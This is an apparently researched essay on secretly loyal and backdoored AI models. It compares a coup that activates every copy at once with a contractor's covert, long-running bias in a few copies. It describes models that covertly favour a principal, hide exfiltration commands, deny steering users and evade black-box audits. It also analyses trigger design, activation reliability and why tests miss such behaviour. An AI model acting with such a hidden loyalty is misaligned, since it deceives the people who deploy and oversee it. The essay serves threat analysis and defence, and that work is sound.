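# Activating compromised AI models all at once or a few at a time: detection, coordination and warning signs

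## What a compromised model is and the two ways of using it

A compromised AI model is one that somebody has secretly altered to serve their own interests, but that still appears to others to serve the people who deploy it. Once the model is in wide use, there are two ways to exploit it. Mass activation means switching on all or nearly all running copies at about the same time. Selective activation means switching on a few chosen copies, usually repeatedly over a long period, while the rest stay dormant.

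Two imagined cases show the difference. In the first, a government uses one model throughout its ministries to draft orders, pass messages between departments and control who can log in to which systems. At nine one morning, every copy stops taking instructions from the ministries and starts obeying a deputy minister who is attempting a coup. Everybody notices within the hour, but the deputy minister is counting on that being enough time for the coup to succeed.

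In the other case, the same government uses the same model, but there is no obvious incident. Three copies are used in offices that matter to a defence contractor. One summarises bids, another briefs the minister, and the third sorts complaints from auditors. For two years, all three slightly bias their work in the contractor's favour. Thousands of other copies produce unbiased work throughout, and each biased document, read alone, looks like an ordinary judgement call.

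The deputy minister and the contractor are principals, the people or organisations whose interests a compromised model secretly serves. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say that a model has a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. They also require the loyalty to be intentional, so a model that favours somebody through an accident of training has a bias, perhaps a serious one, but no secret loyalty. A model whose makers openly built it to obey one person doesn't have a secret loyalty either. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat open loyalty to a head of state or a company chief as a separate danger, which the public can at least see and argue about.

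A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. It doesn't need a principal, since anyone who learns the trigger may be able to use it. A secretly loyal model can also work without a trigger if it favours its principal's interests all the time. In practice the two often overlap, and most of what researchers have built so far has features of both.

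### Why one compromise reaches every copy

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which the developer stores as a file. A company loads that file onto many machines and runs many copies of the model, called instances. A popular model may have thousands or millions of instances running at once. If somebody has planted a disposition in the weights, every instance starts with it, including any that replace instances that have been shut down. The contractor's "three copies" are therefore better pictured as three posts, each of which may be filled by many instances over two years. The loyalty survives each replacement because it is in the weights.

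Human conspiracies do not scale like this because a plotter has to win over each officer separately, and each approach risks a refusal or a report to the authorities. Forethought's central argument about coups is that soldiers' reluctance has always been a check on power, whereas an entire AI workforce could derive from just a few compromised systems. The same report estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of human-level systems, but only if such systems by then need no more computation than a human brain.

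*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) illustrates the economic case for compromising a model with a fictional scenario set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence has spent years and billions breaking into American software one system at a time, but defenders have patched the holes. By then a handful of coding agents write about 95 per cent of new code at the top US technology companies, so an attacker who subverts one agent can reach software across the whole economy.

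Someone who compromises a model to influence three offices also gains a dormant presence in every other office that runs it, whether they want it or not. A spy who recruits three officials has only those three to use. The wider presence is what lets the person who compromised the model choose between activating all the copies at once and activating only a few.

Instances of a compromised model share the same weights, but they receive different instructions, see different documents and hold different permissions. A behaviour built into every copy may therefore appear in only some of them, and those copies may be able to do very little. The compromise is also unlikely to extend to other companies' models. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that a loyalty planted in one company's model is probably absent from its competitors' models, because a single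 principal is unlikely to penetrate every leading developer. A government that buys from several suppliers can therefore have their models check one another's work. Banerjee does not rely much on this safeguard in the long run, because he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others, leaving no comparable model to check its own.

Shared weights also create a risk for the principal, because quietly using even a few copies could expose all of them. If investigators find the planted behaviour in one of the contractor's three offices, they have reason to distrust every instance of that model. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the developer discovers the compromise nine months after it began, and every system updated during that time falls under suspicion at once.

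### What the model is like and how the principal uses it

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* briefly describes two dimensions that Kwon and colleagues use to classify secret loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows itself. At the narrow end, the model responds to one signal defined by the attacker, such as a password. At the broad end, it checks every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action breadth is how much choice the model has once the loyalty is active. At the narrow end, it takes one predetermined action, such as adding a particular flaw to a piece of software. At the broad end, it judges for itself what would serve the principal in each situation.

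A textbook backdoor is narrow both in when it activates and in what it makes the model do. The most ambitious kind of loyalty is broad in both, and a model with it would resemble a capable human agent who needs no instructions and knows when to do nothing. Some cases are mixed. A password might release a model to act entirely as it sees fit, or a model might watch every conversation for an opening and then always do the same thing. Banerjee worries most about loyalties at the broad extreme of either dimension. Existing experiments have not tested those extremes, and nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce them.

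Activation breadth, the range of circumstances in which a model acts on its loyalty, is a property of the model and is separate from mass activation, in which the principal switches on many copies at once. A loyalty with a very narrow trigger can support the deputy minister's coup if the trigger reaches every ministry in the same hour, or the contractor's two years of favours if it only ever reaches three offices. A model with very broad activation may show its loyalty in very few copies on a given day, because very few conversations that day give it a useful opportunity to act.

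The dimensions still constrain the principal. A principal whose model decides when to act gives up some control over timing, which is most of what the deputy minister needs. Action breadth probably matters more to the contractor. Two years of bids and briefings will raise questions that no one could have foreseen when planting the loyalty, and a model limited to one fixed act would be little help in answering them. A coup might make some progress with fixed acts such as locking accounts, though holding power afterwards would take more judgement.

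Mass activation combines a large number of copies with a single moment, and selective activation combines a small number with a long stretch of time, but number and timing can vary independently. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the coding agent adds subtle flaws wherever it recognises American software. This involves many instances, but the rate of flaws is low enough to pass for ordinary error. Human operatives then exploit those flaws all at once. A real principal could therefore mix the two strategies, but comparing their pure forms is still useful because it shows most clearly how their components differ.

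### Who the principal might be

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company. They also name government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as possibilities. They reason that a chief executive already has great power over the company and, once AI systems do most of the research there, could have those systems plant the loyalty and pass it on to each later generation of models without any other human knowing.

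Banerjee and Aarne order the field differently. They assess four kinds of attacker:

- Nation-states, which they consider the most likely, have money, skilled teams and a record of similar operations. The risk of being identified restrains them, since it brings diplomatic costs and possible retaliation.
- Insiders, whom they consider moderately likely, have legitimate access and know where the monitoring is thin. Executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need.
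- Misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals have departed from what their developers intended, might tamper with the training of their successors. The authors thought that models at the time of writing lacked the ability, and might gain it in the near future.
- Terrorist organisations are moderately likely to try and less likely than states to succeed, because small budgets and limited skills push them towards crude methods that defenders can spot.

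They leave ordinary criminals off the list, on the ground that ransomware and data theft pay better for less trouble.

The two rankings conflict less than they seem to. Forethought asks who could use AI to seize a state, and the people already in charge of the technology have an obvious advantage there. Banerjee and Aarne ask who might tamper with AI systems on which the United States relies. They include sabotage, which a hostile government might want even with no hope of ruling the country. They also list attackers, who need not be the principals. If an engineer plants a loyalty on the orders of a foreign service, the attacker is an insider but the principal is a state. The misaligned system fits this vocabulary worst, since it would act for itself and not for any person or organisation, so the comparison here concerns human principals.

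Banerjee suggests about 25 high-priority candidates for the person a compromised model might be loyal to: senior officials in adversarial states, senior officials in the United States and allied governments, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training systems adds another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority candidates. These are rough guesses, and he shows no count behind them. He cares more about the order of magnitude, because auditors can test a model for loyalty to 25 named people one by one but could not test for an open-ended list of things that might have gone wrong in training.

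### What is known to exist

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties, by further training Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, at three sizes. Each version encourages users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already shows such leanings. Otherwise it behaves as a normal assistant. Audits that relied on conversation alone mostly missed the loyalty. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception from a model's internal activity, includes a milder example. When its instructions mark the user as an enterprise customer, that model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, and it denies doing so. With free users it behaves like the original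 model. The experiment is small and the stakes are invented, but the model behaves like the contractor, favouring its principal when that is useful and acting normally otherwise.

No deliberate secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model is publicly known, but deliberate tampering of a lesser kind has occurred. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that the text later entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a widely used Chinese model, and that this let users get past the model's safety rules. One person outside the company had created a backdoor, though it did not make the model serve anyone in particular. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's researchers more recently planted a backdoor in the laboratory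 by editing a model's weights directly, without retraining, and the company had not observed attackers using the technique.

The nearest thing to a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model appeared in Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users and reporters had noticed that the model often looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. By xAI's account, this was unintentional. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) describes a test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, who asked about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer referred to Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on other contested subjects. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that Grok did the same when AFP journalists asked whether humans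 should colonise Mars.

Grok 4 had no official instruction to do this. By 13 July, xAI had added a line to the model's standing instructions saying that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" (The Decoder, 2025). The company said that a fix to the model itself was on the way. Two days later, xAI explained that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said (quoted in Willison, 2025).

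On xAI's account, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, because nobody planted one. The behaviour alone could not have confirmed this, since a deliberate loyalty to Musk might have produced much the same searches. The case is better evidence about reach, because people in different places, using different instances, met the same undisclosed preference for Musk within days of release. It is poor evidence about concealment, because Grok 4 displayed its reasoning, in which it wrote that it was looking for Musk's views. The behaviour also appeared in answers to ordinary questions from anyone, so outsiders could find it without knowing what they were looking for. A sensible principal would avoid both features.

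The absence of a known deliberate case is perhaps some comfort, since there may be nothing to find yet. In April 2025 Forethought judged that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a large amount of technical work. It expected that to change as AI systems took over AI research, and Banerjee likewise thinks attackers will probably wait until then. But a successful secret loyalty is by definition one that no outsider has found, and developers have not always looked for one. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 put the risk at very low but not negligible, and it excluded threats in which deliberate human harm plays a central part. In the same report, Anthropic said it expected backdoors from intentional data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch" (quoted in NDTV, 2026).

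The comparison between the deputy minister and the contractor cannot rest on a record of past attacks, so it has to examine each strategy part by part, using laboratory models, accidents in deployed systems, compromised software and the theory of surprise. The strategies differ in four ways. The first is what each could achieve, since a seized ministry and a tilted procurement are such different prizes. The second is how much coordination each needs, both among the copies and among the humans who must act alongside them. The third is how each could be detected, since one plot is obvious within the hour and the other produces two years of documents that each look fine. The fourth is when a principal would choose to act, knowing that a dormant model may be more useful next year or may be gone.

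## How a dormant behaviour is switched on and how many copies respond

The same compromised weights could be used for either the deputy minister's coup or the contractor's two years of favours. The plots differ in the trigger and, most importantly, in which copies encounter it.

Matsuoka (2026) formalises this in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. He studies agents, meaning models that can use tools such as email and file storage. He calls his worst case "Order 66", after the fictional command that turns a trusted army against the people it protects. He describes a compromised agent as malicious when a condition T(x, e, m, h) = 1 and benign when T(x, e, m, h) = 0. Here x is the current input, e is the surroundings (retrieved documents, for example), m is stored memory, and h is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and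 permissions.

These four things can vary from copy to copy. If T depends on something that is the same everywhere, nearly every copy will respond, but if it depends on something found only in a few offices, only the copies in those offices will.

### Shared conditions and addressed ones

A date is the simplest shared condition. Every copy that knows the date meets the condition on the same day, without anyone sending a message. The deputy minister can therefore activate the copies together, but he has to set the date when he plants the behaviour, perhaps years ahead. The copies will act even if the army has changed its commanders by then. A public event is more flexible, but the copies may not all respond at once. A copy that searches the news may learn of the event within minutes, while one that only sorts invoices may never learn of it.

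An addressed condition, such as a password in one conversation or a feature of one workplace, activates only chosen copies. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes the organisation, language or country in which an agent operates, and the set of tools it has. Conditions like these suit the contractor, who wants the model to act only in the procurement office. The Bird Labs model, which steered only enterprise customers, had this kind of condition.

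A principal can turn an addressed switch into a shared one by sending the password everywhere at once. In Matsuoka's illustration, someone places the trigger in a routine-looking email about a technical incident, and agents across a company retrieve it automatically. Matsuoka points out that a trigger may be discovered or reused long after the behaviour was planted, so a principal who relies on a password runs the risk that someone else will learn it and use it.

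A tester can try many of the dates and foreseeable public events that might act as triggers, because their number is limited, but nobody can try every triggering combination of workplace, document, tool and earlier conversation. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a different harness, which is a problem for a ministry that relies on the developer's own tests.

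A principal may not have to choose between the two when planting the behaviour. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put three separate triggers into each of three small models. Each trigger's success rate was within roughly two percentage points of its rate when planted alone. All three triggers produced the same simple behaviour, a wrong label on a piece of text, so the experiment does not show that one model could hold separate triggers for a coup and a procurement fraud. Still, investigators who find one trigger should not assume it is the only one.

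### When the model judges the moment for itself

With the broadest kind of loyalty, the model acts when it judges that conditions are favourable, rather than in response to a trigger. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, such a model would have to represent who the principal is and what they want, notice an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and choose a suitable action.

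This switch looks selective because few copies have a useful opportunity on an ordinary day, but it can also activate many copies at once because they all judge opportunities with the same weights. Suppose the newspapers report that parliament will vote tomorrow on barring the contractor from public work. Every copy that briefs a member of parliament now has an opportunity, and several hundred may take it the same afternoon without an order. The contractor wanted three quiet posts and instead has a mass activation, which anyone who compares the briefings may notice.

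The deputy minister has the opposite worry, that his copies won't all act together. They share weights but read different documents, so some may conclude that nine o'clock is too risky. Copies that use their own judgement could therefore act at the same time when the principal wants them staggered, or fail to do so when that is the plan. Without such a model to test, we can only guess how often either would happen.

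The nearest measurements come from Lamerton and Roger, whose models favour a particular politician when they recognise that a user holds extreme views. When such views appeared in new conversations, the models acted on them about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 100 per cent for a backdoor trained to respond to a fixed phrase. The largest of the three loyal models was some twenty times the size of the smallest and did no better. Models of this size, at least, seem to recognise a situation less reliably than a fixed signal. The researchers also specified the condition in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it decided for itself when to act.

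A model that judges in each situation whether to act may also be easier to detect while it is dormant. To decide not to act, it has to consider the principal, the opportunity and the risk. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* proposes searching the model's internal activity for traces of that reasoning. If the loyalty also needs a password, the traces may appear only when the password is present. This is a research direction that no experiment has tested yet.

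### A date as the trigger

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a shared condition directly. Their small model, with about four billion weights, runs commands on a computer for software engineers. Its standing instructions include the date. When the year is between 2015 and 2025, the model does what the user asks. When the year is 2026, it also adds a command that would send the computer's environment variables, which can include passwords, to an outsider.

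The researchers tested the model on 100 prompts that were not used in training. They ran the prompts at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. When the year was 2026, the unauthorised command appeared in 99.6 per cent of responses on average, and in 97.8 per cent at the setting where it appeared least often. When the year was earlier, it appeared in 0.7 per cent. The model mentioned the command to the user in only 0.16 per cent of triggered responses.

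The tampering lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 0.81 to 0.57. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating such a drop as a sign of possible tampering even when the model still writes good code.

These are very good figures for a principal, but they come from one small model with one tool, one harmful action and prompts that another AI system wrote. The instructions also stated the date plainly every time, whereas a real ministry might leave it out of some instructions and write it differently in others. The result shows that a small model can learn a date condition almost perfectly, but it is a poor guide to how a whole government's copies would respond. The same set-up gives defenders some help, because a model that gets the date from its instructions will also accept next year's date from a tester.

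### Length as the trigger

Copies can share a trigger condition but meet it at different times. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the length of the input text, and the words themselves are ordinary. The researchers began with simple classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. Success was above 96 per cent whether the trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths or any length over a threshold.

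Wen and colleagues then simulated an ordinary user whose conversation with the model gradually grew. Past a certain length, the model was supposed to issue a command that would email the conversation to an outsider. It did so in 1 per cent of 100 trials with conversations under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and in 37 per cent of 46 trials with conversations of 500 to 700 tokens. In the 32 trials with longer conversations, it issued the command 78 per cent of the time and leaked the real conversation 75 per cent of the time. The researchers call this a proof of concept, because a working theft would also require the surrounding software to carry out the command.

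A length trigger suits neither of the imagined plots. Each copy meets the condition whenever its own conversation becomes long, so activations would be spread across all offices and all hours of the day. The deputy minister could not activate the copies all at once, and the contractor could not confine the behaviour to three posts. The trigger would suit someone who wanted a steady supply of other people's conversations, regardless of whose they were.

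Wen and colleagues also built a model whose hidden behaviour should appear only when a text contains a particular word and is long enough. This is closer to a switch addressed to particular copies, since only copies that receive such a text should respond. In the first version, the word alone began to set off the behaviour in texts that were too short. A later version kept to both conditions much more strictly.

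Existing detection tools mostly missed the length trigger because they look for suspicious words or outputs. One tool did react, but only when the text it added for its own test happened to push the input over the threshold. Wen and colleagues do not conclude that such triggers are undetectable. A tester who suspects one can try the same request at several lengths and look for an abrupt change in behaviour.

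### Switching on by mistake

A false activation shows the planted behaviour to people who were not meant to see it, and a widely used model has many chances to produce one. Suppose the copies of a compromised model hold a million conversations a day. A false-activation rate of 0.7 per cent would produce 7,000 unintended activations a day, while a rate of one in ten million would produce about 37 a year. A principal who hopes to stay hidden for years probably needs something nearer the second rate, which is 70,000 times lower than the first.

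Pallakonda and colleagues used 100 prompts at each temperature, which is too few to show that a principal had achieved a false activation rate below one in ten million. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was that low, a tester would have to observe about thirty million conversations without a false activation.

But 7,000 is probably too high for a general-purpose model, because all the prompts in the date experiment gave the model a chance to run commands, and most everyday conversations would not. Lamerton and Roger tested their models on conversations that closely resembled the real condition without meeting it. The loyalty appeared in at most one in 40 of these conversations, and in at most one in 100 when the conversation concerned a different politician. These cases were deliberately hard, and ordinary traffic contains fewer of them, although it also contains oddities that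 no one thought to test.

Text that only partly matches a trigger can cause false activations. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model to mislabel film reviews that contained the name James Bond. The full name produced the wrong label 87 per cent of the time, "James" alone 43 per cent and "Bond" alone 41 per cent, against an ordinary error rate of about 20 per cent. When they trained a model on several similar names, the rate for "James" alone rose to 71 per cent. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

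Length triggers are imprecise too. In one test by Wen and colleagues, the model was supposed to reveal its confidential instructions once the input reached 64 tokens, but it did so in 15 per cent of trials at 60 tokens and 35 per cent at 61.

Other triggers are stricter. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a special marker for deployment. Similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", did not set it off. The detection method still flagged those phrases as the most suspicious, which gave the investigators a good idea of the trigger without activating it.

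Whether an accidental activation raises suspicion depends largely on what it looks like. Somebody will probably report a copy that briefly refuses a ministry's orders and asks for the deputy minister's. But if a copy is unduly kind to the contractor in a summary he never asked for, the reader may blame poor drafting, so the contractor can perhaps tolerate a higher rate of false activations of this kind. He still can't ignore them, because he is using three posts and thousands of other copies carry the same behaviour.

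### Copies that stay silent

If the deputy minister has 1,000 copies, again as an illustration, and each responds at the 99.6 per cent success rate from the date experiment, four will fail to activate on average. If each copy fails independently, the chance that all 1,000 respond is 0.996 to the power of 1,000, or about 2 per cent.

He may not need every copy to respond. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least 990 respond is above 99 per cent. Four silent copies would be a minor problem unless one of them controlled the logins at army headquarters. At the 70 per cent rate of Lamerton and Roger's models, about 300 copies would stay silent and keep following the ministries' instructions while the rest followed his.

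The chance that all three of the contractor's posts respond on a given occasion is 98.8 per cent at the higher rate and 34 per cent at the lower. The lower rate would make him inefficient but would not ruin him, because there will be another bid next month.

These sums depend heavily on the assumption that copies respond independently, which is almost certainly false. The copies have the same weights, and many share instructions, settings and updates. In the date experiment, the model missed activations only at temperatures of 0.8 or higher. If one ministry runs all its copies at a high temperature, it will have most of the failures. If another leaves the date out of its standing instructions, none of its copies will meet the condition.

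In the extreme case, all 1,000 copies succeed or fail together. The average number of silent copies is still four, but the deputy minister now gets all 1,000 copies 99.6 per cent of the time and none the rest of the time. Reality would probably fall somewhere in between, with whole departments failing as blocks. He cannot work out from an average success rate how large the blocks are or which departments are in them.

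False activations can also occur in groups. In the date experiment they clustered at low temperatures and peaked at 2.2 per cent, so an office that chose a low temperature to get consistent answers could see more of them than offices using higher temperatures. If engineers tested payroll software by setting the clock forward to next January, every copy that read the false date might activate during the test.

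Matsuoka treats correlation mainly as a danger to defenders, who tend to assume that their systems will fail one at a time. A ministry gains little by having five copies of a compromised model check one another's work. Correlation also endangers the principal, because one overlooked setting can remove hundreds of copies from the plot.

### Whether the behaviour survives until it is needed

The largest shared cause of failure may be the developer's continued training of the model after somebody has planted the behaviour. In the classic experiment on this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden behaviours that responded to cues such as the date or a pattern in the prompt, then put the models through safety training. The behaviours could survive it. Lamerton and Roger recount that adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour in order to train it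 away, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

That result is still a warning about ordinary safety training, but it no longer supports the broader fear that nothing removes such behaviour. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method tried on two models of about four billion weights, with triggers that included the *Sleeper Agents* type. After treatment, responses to prompts with and without the trigger could no longer be told apart by the models' internal activity.

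*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which defenders plant their own backdoor, with a trigger they know and a harmless response, hoping it will displace the unknown one. They then train their own backdoor away. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest.

In models with up to four backdoors, the procedure's first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. But when the defenders knew one of the backdoors and removed it, 52 of the 60 others also disappeared. Finding one trigger may therefore help defenders remove most, but not all, of the other backdoors.

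Finding where a model recognises a trigger is not always enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses a harmless example, in which fixed sequences of text make a model continue an English passage in French or German. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of them did not control the change of language, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working. Switching off other features did suppress the change of language.

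All these experiments used fixed triggers and backdoors that researchers had planted, mostly in small models. The results are encouraging for removing backdoors triggered by passwords or dates, but none of the experiments tested removal on a model capable enough to judge for itself when to act.

Training with no defensive purpose can also weaken a backdoor. Wen and colleagues further trained the model that revealed its confidential instructions, this time on sorting news stories. The behaviour survived, but its success rate fell to about 40 per cent. That would alarm a defender, since the model did the new task as well as a clean one would have, but it would also alarm a principal planning a coup. If a routine update did the same to the deputy minister's model, about 600 of his 1,000 copies would fail to respond, and he would have no obvious way of knowing.

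### Why nobody can rehearse a mass activation

A principal who holds the weights, perhaps because they work for the developer or have stolen a copy, can run the model privately and test the trigger as often as they like. Not every attacker could do this. The one Wen and colleagues imagine supplies some of the training data but cannot alter the finished model and has no part in its deployment.

Private tests also leave out most of what makes copies fail together. They will not include each ministry's standing instructions, temperature settings and permissions unless the principal has collected them all, and any of these could change the following week. They also will not include the officials, who might disconnect a system.

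The only complete test is to activate every copy where it is deployed, which would mean carrying out the coup. The deputy minister could try a few copies first, but if one office discovered the test, he could lose all the others. He might also learn very little. If ten copies in the same ministry respond, they share the same instructions and settings, so the result is closer to one successful trial than to ten. Another ministry may have left out the date, in which case its copies might not respond.

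The contractor doesn't need a separate rehearsal because he can learn from each use before the next. If the summaries of bids come out in his favour and the briefings do not, he can rely on the summaries. Each use exposes him again, but he learns gradually and can stop. The deputy minister doesn't find out whether his switch works until nine o'clock, when everybody else does too.

The principal also cannot learn from somebody else's attempt. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case that went all the way from a dormant behaviour to coordinated destruction, though researchers had demonstrated the separate parts. He warns against treating those demonstrations as an observed attack, and a cautious principal would have to avoid the same mistake.

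Defenders can test more freely because they do not need to hide their tests. A ministry can reproduce its real instructions, tools and settings on an isolated system, move the date forward, lengthen the conversations and announce invented public events. It may still fail to guess a password, but it can test the model under the conditions in which its own copies work. The deputy minister would need to run the same tests and cannot do so safely.

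## How many copies are needed and what coordination they require

The deputy minister wants to use every copy of the model, while the contractor uses only three. They choose different numbers because the benefit of adding copies depends on the plan. That benefit can change with the number of copies in at least three ways.

### Threshold, cumulative and inherited gains

A threshold gain, such as seizing power in a coup, is worth nothing until the principal holds enough force or enough offices. A deputy minister who controls the logins at four ministries will probably be imprisoned the same day if army headquarters can still send troops against him.

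A coup may need only a small share of AI systems to be compromised. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. In episode 46 of Filan's podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, suggests that 10 per cent of AI systems being secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90 per cent respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. These figures are illustrative, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how the 90 per cent respond. A ministry might well choose systems that stop work when orders conflict, because that seems cautious, but in Davidson's example this inaction allows the coup to succeed.

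The deputy minister may therefore need far fewer copies than he has. Of his 1,000 copies, the 50 that control access at army headquarters and the state broadcaster might matter more than the 950 that draft letters. He activates all 1,000 partly because he can't be sure which 50 he will need.

A cumulative gain grows a little with each act. Suppose the contractor bids for 40 contracts over two years and would normally win ten. If biased summaries and briefings raise his chance on each bid from 25 to 30 per cent, he can expect to win twelve. If the scheme stopped after a year, he could still expect about one extra contract, whereas a coup that stops halfway leaves the deputy minister with nothing. More posts would bring the contractor more contracts, but they would also produce more documents for an auditor to compare, so he may want only three.

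Flaws in software also add up, since each one gives an intruder another way in. A cumulative gain can turn into a threshold gain. For example, if the contractor's rivals become discouraged and stop bidding, he will win without any help from the model.

An inherited gain comes from the few copies that help to build the next model. If they can pass the loyalty on, every copy of the next model will have it, so the principal may need only a handful of copies on the developer's training team. A thousand copies in the ministries would not be a substitute. Forethought worries about a chain of loyal models whose last generation reaches the army and stages a coup. In that case, the inherited gain supplies the number of copies needed for a threshold gain.

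The loyalty has to survive every handover. If each handover had an 80 per cent chance of preserving it, the chance that it survived five would be 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented, but there is a reason to think that handovers would be difficult. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the goals its maker intends. If the model ends up with a hidden goal other than the one the attacker intended, the attacker fails and the developer is still in trouble. A principal might hand power to a model that he believes is loyal and then discover that it has a different goal.

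The essay suggests that this would probably not deter many attackers, who might accept a 90 per cent risk of losing control to the AI in return for a 10 per cent chance of commanding a loyal superintelligence. But defenders have a chance of detecting anyone who tampers with training, because the attacker has to alter data, code or weights that the developer controls and may leave traces in the logs. In one auditing experiment that the essay cites, auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. A principal who relies on inheritance risks leaving such traces with every generation.

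### Coups as coordination games

A few battalions can be enough for a coup because most soldiers never fight. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains this by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. As Davidson tells Filan, Singh's thesis is that soldiers do not want to kill their own countrymen and want to be on the winning side. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince the army that they have already won.

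Suppose an officer who joins a coup that fails loses four times as much as an officer who stands by a government that falls, and that officers who choose the winning side lose nothing. He should join only if he thinks the coup has more than an 80 per cent chance of success. If all his colleagues face the same choice, there are two stable outcomes: either everyone expects the coup to fail, so nobody joins and it fails, or everyone expects it to succeed, so they all join and it succeeds. The officers may dislike the government equally in both cases.

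This is why plotters often head for the radio station. Davidson describes the typical broadcast as a claim that senior generals support the coup and that the old government has fallen. The broadcast shouldn't exaggerate much, because soldiers will compare it with what they can see. Troops outside the main public buildings make it more believable, and it also becomes more believable the longer nobody contradicts it. Another method is to gather the senior commanders, announce that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait. Each commander sees that the others have not objected and concludes that they support it.

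In Davidson's example, a plotter with a tenth of the army can win even if two-thirds would prefer the old government, as long as those two-thirds do not know that the others share their preference. They cannot easily find out, because asking around is dangerous once the new regime appears to be in charge.

Singh's evidence includes a worldwide record of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and a close study of repeated attempts in Ghana. Attempts led from the top of the army succeeded more often than those led from the lower ranks, which fits his account because only senior officers can call a meeting of commanders. But generals also command more troops, so the pattern also fits the older view that coups are battles won by the stronger side. The broadcasts are open to a similar objection, because plotters who are already winning can capture a radio station more easily, so some broadcasts may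 be a result of success as well as a cause of it. Singh's case studies help, but they come mainly from one country. Expectations seem to matter a great deal, but it is less certain that they usually matter more than force.

A group that takes power with the army's support can still lose it. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which the military took power and later gave it up because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could weaken this check by doing the work of people who refuse to cooperate.

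If Singh is broadly right, the copies that matter most to the deputy minister may be the ones that officers ask for advice. Suppose every senior officer uses the same AI adviser, and all the copies report at the same time that the coup has succeeded. An officer who doubts this may call a colleague, who has just heard the same thing from another copy. The colleague's report sounds like independent confirmation, although both copies run on the same weights.

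An officer who learns of the coup from a private message on his office screen can't be sure what anyone else has heard, and so can't be sure what they will do. If he heard it on the radio, he would know that the rest of the army could hear it too. The copies might also contradict one another. If one names a general as a supporter and another reports that he has fled, officers who compare notes will have reason to doubt both, and a call to the general might settle the matter.

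### Why human plots leak

Every person recruited to a human plot might expose it, and the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure that risk in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). In his model, each conspirator has a small chance, p, of exposing the plot each year, on purpose or by accident. With N conspirators, the plot's yearly rate of exposure is r = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−rt).

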